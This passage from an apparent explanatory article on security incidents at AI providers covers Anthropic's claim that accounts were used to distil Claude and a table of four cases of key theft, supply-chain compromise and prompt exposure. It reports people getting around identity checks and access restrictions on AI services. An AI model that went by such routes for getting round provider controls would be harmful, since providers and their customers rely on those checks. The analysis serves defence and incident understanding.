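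The accusations come from Anthropic, a competitor of the three laboratories, which also used them to argue for export controls on advanced chips. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't check most of that evidence. The three laboratories had not responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. OpenAI, also a competitor, provided some support when it told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, according to Just Security. The argument for checking identity holds whichever laboratories were behind the accounts, since any determined customer could use the same method.

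### Thefts that never reach the record

The four cases with the fullest accounts differ in almost every respect.

| Case | What attackers obtained | Main control that failed | How someone noticed | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | A key for public models | A login check that failed open | Staff could not match usage to an evaluation | Three weeks | About $600,000 in free credits |
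| LiteLLM | Control of its code and releases | Revocation of a leaked key | Staff learned of the malicious release | 11 days from break-in to release | Unknown |
| Hosting companies | Customers' prompts | Security inside the supplier | Outside researchers planted keys | Since mid-July in the earliest case | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Answers for training other models | Identity checks on new accounts | Patterns across accounts | Not published | Not published |

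Thefts that nobody notices never appear in incident reports. The thefts at the hosting companies would probably have stayed hidden if Dragos had not sent its test prompts.

Large losses are more likely to become public than small ones, so published cases don't prove that spending caps work. Suppose thieves steal 100 keys. The owners of the 90 keys with a low cap lose $500 each, and the owners of the 10 without a cap lose $100,000 each. If victims report only losses above $10,000, every published case will involve a key without a cap. The published cases would look the same if none of the 100 keys had a cap and 90 of the thieves had chosen to spend only $500.

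To measure how much spending caps reduce losses, researchers would have to compare similar organisations with and without them, including those that attackers never robbed. Even without that comparison, it's clear that if the provider enforces a cap of $5,000 a day and the thief can't raise it, the thief can't spend more than that in a day, however many keys the account has.
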